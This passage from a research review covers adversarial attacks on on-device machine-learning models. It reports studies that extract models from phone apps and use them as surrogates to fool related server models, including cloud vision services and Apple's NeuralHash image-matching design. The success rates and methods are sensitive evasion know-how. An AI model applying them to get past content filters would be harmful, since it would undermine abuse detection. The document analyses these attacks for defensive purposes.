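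Encryption slows an attacker down, but a phone has to decrypt a model to run it. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), researchers studied apps that do protect their models. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps whose machine-learning features they could run, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. Because developers reuse models and protection methods, those 18 recoveries affected 347 apps.

iPhones are harder to study. Core ML, Apple's format for on-device models, does not give outsiders the trained parameters. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iOS apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They had picked some of the apps because they expected to find models there. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps, 190 contained models, or about 8%. The researchers attacked ten Core ML models without having the parameters and succeeded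 75% of the time on average. They also found that the same app regularly uses different models on Android and iOS. A provider that does this publishes two relatives of its server model, and an attacker can use whichever is easier to open.

Withdrawing a model from the app store does not remove it from circulation. AndroZoo, an archive that researchers use, holds more than 19 million Android apps. Hong and colleagues point out that providers often update their models, and that nobody knows whether a series of slightly different releases helps an attacker more than a single release. They also note that a company may use one server model for several services, such as screening stored files and uploaded videos. Publishing one on-device model derived from that server model could then expose all of those services.

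*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists a narrower attack surface as an advantage of running a model on the device. This advantage applies only if no related model runs on a server.

### Exact parameters against a guessed surrogate

Someone who has a model's parameters may not be able to compute its gradients, because TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), the most common format for phone models, only lets a program run the model forwards. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, extracted 244 TFLite models from a pool of 173,905 Android apps and converted 226 of them into a form that provides gradients, whereas existing tools could convert only 16.

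They then attacked nine image classifiers, once with the converted model and once with a guessed surrogate, a similar public network that they had fine-tuned on their own data. Their headline result is a rise in the success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%. Both figures come from a single ImageNet classifier, and the attack with the guessed surrogate had a perturbation budget a hundred times larger. The table gives the percentage of images on which untargeted PGD succeeded with each method at equal budgets, with the converted model's figure first.

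| Euclidean budget | ImageNet classifier | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.0 / 4.6 | 35.9 / 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 / 5.6 | 51.1 / 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 99.7 / 10.2 | 99.4 / 17.3 |

At the largest budget, attacks using the guessed surrogate succeeded 2% to 41% of the time across the nine models, while attacks with direct access succeeded at least 96% of the time. In the direct experiment, a ResNet50 that the attacker trained independently did about two-thirds as much damage as a white-box attack, but the attacker had the provider's own training data, which is public. The budgets and networks also differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that outsiders build worse surrogates for real products than CIFAR-10 results imply. If so, publishing an on-device model adds more risk than the laboratory baseline indicates, and hardening that model is more useful.

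Some app developers build on public models, which makes their own models easier to attack. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found 267 TFLite models in 62,822 Android apps and set aside 182 identical ones that came from a Google framework. Of the remaining 85, 61% had a structure more than 80% similar to that of a model on TensorFlow Hub, a public library, and about half shared a large part of their parameters with one. In tests on ten such models, attacks were more than three times as successful when the attacker knew which public model the target was based on. A company whose server model is based on a public one is therefore exposed to some extent, whatever it ships to phones.

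Attackers also have to work out what input a model expects and what its outputs mean. Standard attack programs worked directly on only 16 of the 245 models that Deng and colleagues collected. After the researchers inferred each model's inputs and outputs from the app's code, they succeeded against 116, or 47%. This step is easier for an explicit-image filter, because its purpose is obvious.

All these attacks targeted the on-device model itself. The researchers showed that an attacker can turn an app's model into a working white-box surrogate, but they did not use it against the provider's server. The attacks between phones in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* did not target the provider's server either.

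### Two cloud services tested in 2022

In a December 2022 paper, Hong and colleagues reported attacks on the server models of two commercial services that train a cloud model and a smaller on-device model from a customer's data. Either company may have changed its service since then.

Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced an on-device model that was functionally identical to the cloud model, differing only in quantisation and in the software libraries that run it. Transfer and query attacks both succeeded about 100% of the time, with fewer than 20 queries. A customer who relied on the standard tools would have published a near-copy of the server model, perhaps without realising it.

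Google's AutoML Vision gave almost the opposite result. Hong and colleagues used it to train a cloud model and an on-device model on CIFAR-10, then attacked the cloud model. The table compares two kinds of surrogate: the on-device model, and six other CIFAR-10 networks of the kinds used in their main experiment. The transfer columns seem to show the fraction of accuracy lost rather than an RFR, because computing an RFR would require a white-box attack on Google's hidden model.

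| Surrogate | FGSM transfer | PGD-10 transfer | P-RGF success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23% |
| AutoML's on-device model | 0.14 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Six other networks | 0.03–0.05 | 0.07–0.13 | 29–35% |

Using the published model as a surrogate helped the attacker under FGSM, but it worked no better than the other networks under PGD-10. It made the query attack, P-RGF, slightly less effective than using no surrogate, so the vulnerability increase for that attack was −3 points.

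Part of the reason may be that the attack was weak. The on-device model was in TFLite format, so the researchers had to approximate its gradients. The attack did less damage with ten steps than with one, which is unusual. Errors in the approximate gradients that built up from step to step could explain this. Zhou and colleagues' later conversion tool would remove much of this difficulty. Repeating the AutoML test with a converted model would show how much protection remains.

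Poor gradients cannot explain everything, because the six other surrogates did no better with PGD-10, and the researchers should have been able to compute their gradients exactly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the cloud service's input format is the cause. The service accepts only whole-number pixel values, and rounding can erase small changes. But rounding moves a pixel value by at most half a brightness step, while a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps. Rounding should therefore harm P-RGF, which relies on small probes, more than a finished transfer example. The service also returned only the predicted class, which further handicaps P-RGF. The transfer attacks seem more likely to have done poorly because the cloud model differed from all seven surrogates or because the service processed the images in a way that disrupted the perturbations.

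### Systems that process one input on both the phone and the server

A provider can also build the server's check separately from anything on the phone. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes such a design for finding known child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos. The phone would use an algorithm called NeuralHash to give each picture a code, meant to stay the same after resizing, cropping or recompression, and compare that code with an encrypted database. Apple's servers could read the matches only after an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 images at first. The servers would then check a reduced copy of each matching image with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would examine the images that matched again.

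The threshold deals with chance errors. Apple found three false matches in 100 million ordinary photographs, assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. This calculation does not cover deliberate forgery, since someone who can alter one harmless picture to match the database can probably alter thirty. Apple included the second hash to reject such forgeries. Educated Guesswork, a website that analysed the design, lists the second hash as one of three countermeasures, along with the secrecy of the database and human review, and notes that Apple did not mention it in the initial announcement.

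The same principle applies to classifiers, although NeuralHash is not one. An on-device model fine-tuned to differ from the server model is still related to it, whereas an attacker has no derived copy of an independent server check. Apple's design also avoids much of the work of maintaining two full models, because the second hash only has to confirm matches that the first has already found. Apple reports no test of how many forgeries would get past both hashes.

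In this design, a forger must fool both hashes, because both have to match before a reviewer sees anything. But a picture that NeuralHash fails to match never reaches the second hash, so the second hash doesn't help against evasion. Because the photo-hosting company is worried about evasion, it would have to run an independent server model on every upload, not only on those the phone's model had flagged.

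The same document describes a classifier in Apple's Messages app that warns children about sexually explicit pictures and runs entirely on the phone. An attacker could use it as a surrogate for a server model only if Apple runs a related model on its servers.

*GateDrain* (2026), a laboratory study, examines a different way of dividing the work, in which the device's model classifies the inputs it is confident about and sends the rest to the cloud. The attacker tries to overload the cloud service by making the device's model less confident. Perturbations crafted on a separate MobileNetV2 raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 69.4%, and a white-box attack on the device's model sent nearly all of them there. Adversarially training the cloud model would not help, because the attack succeeds as soon as the cloud receives the request.

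A provider might instead publish only the first layers of its model and keep the rest on the server. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who has neither part but intercepts the values that the device sends to the cloud. On CIFAR-10, training a surrogate to reproduce those values in addition to the model's outputs raised the success rate of transferred PGD attacks at 8/255 from 61% to 96%. Keeping the final layers secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can observe what the device transmits.

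### Adversarial training in deployed models

The app studies measured how often attacks succeed, and developers' training methods cannot be inferred from those rates. At the smallest budget, Zhou and colleagues fooled one of their nine classifiers 89% of the time and another less than 1% of the time. Adversarial training could produce such a gap, but so could differences in the task or the images.

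The similarities that Huang and colleagues found are more suggestive. A developer who fine-tunes a public MobileNet probably starts from a model with standard training and wants to avoid the expense of training from scratch. Adversarial training would bring back much of that expense. Hong and colleagues describe services like SageMaker and AutoML as attractive to people with little machine-learning expertise. Customers of these services depend on whatever training the service offers.

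Nasr and colleagues have come closest to directly testing adversarial training in a deployed system, in an experiment where they hardened a private version of Magika, a file-type detector.
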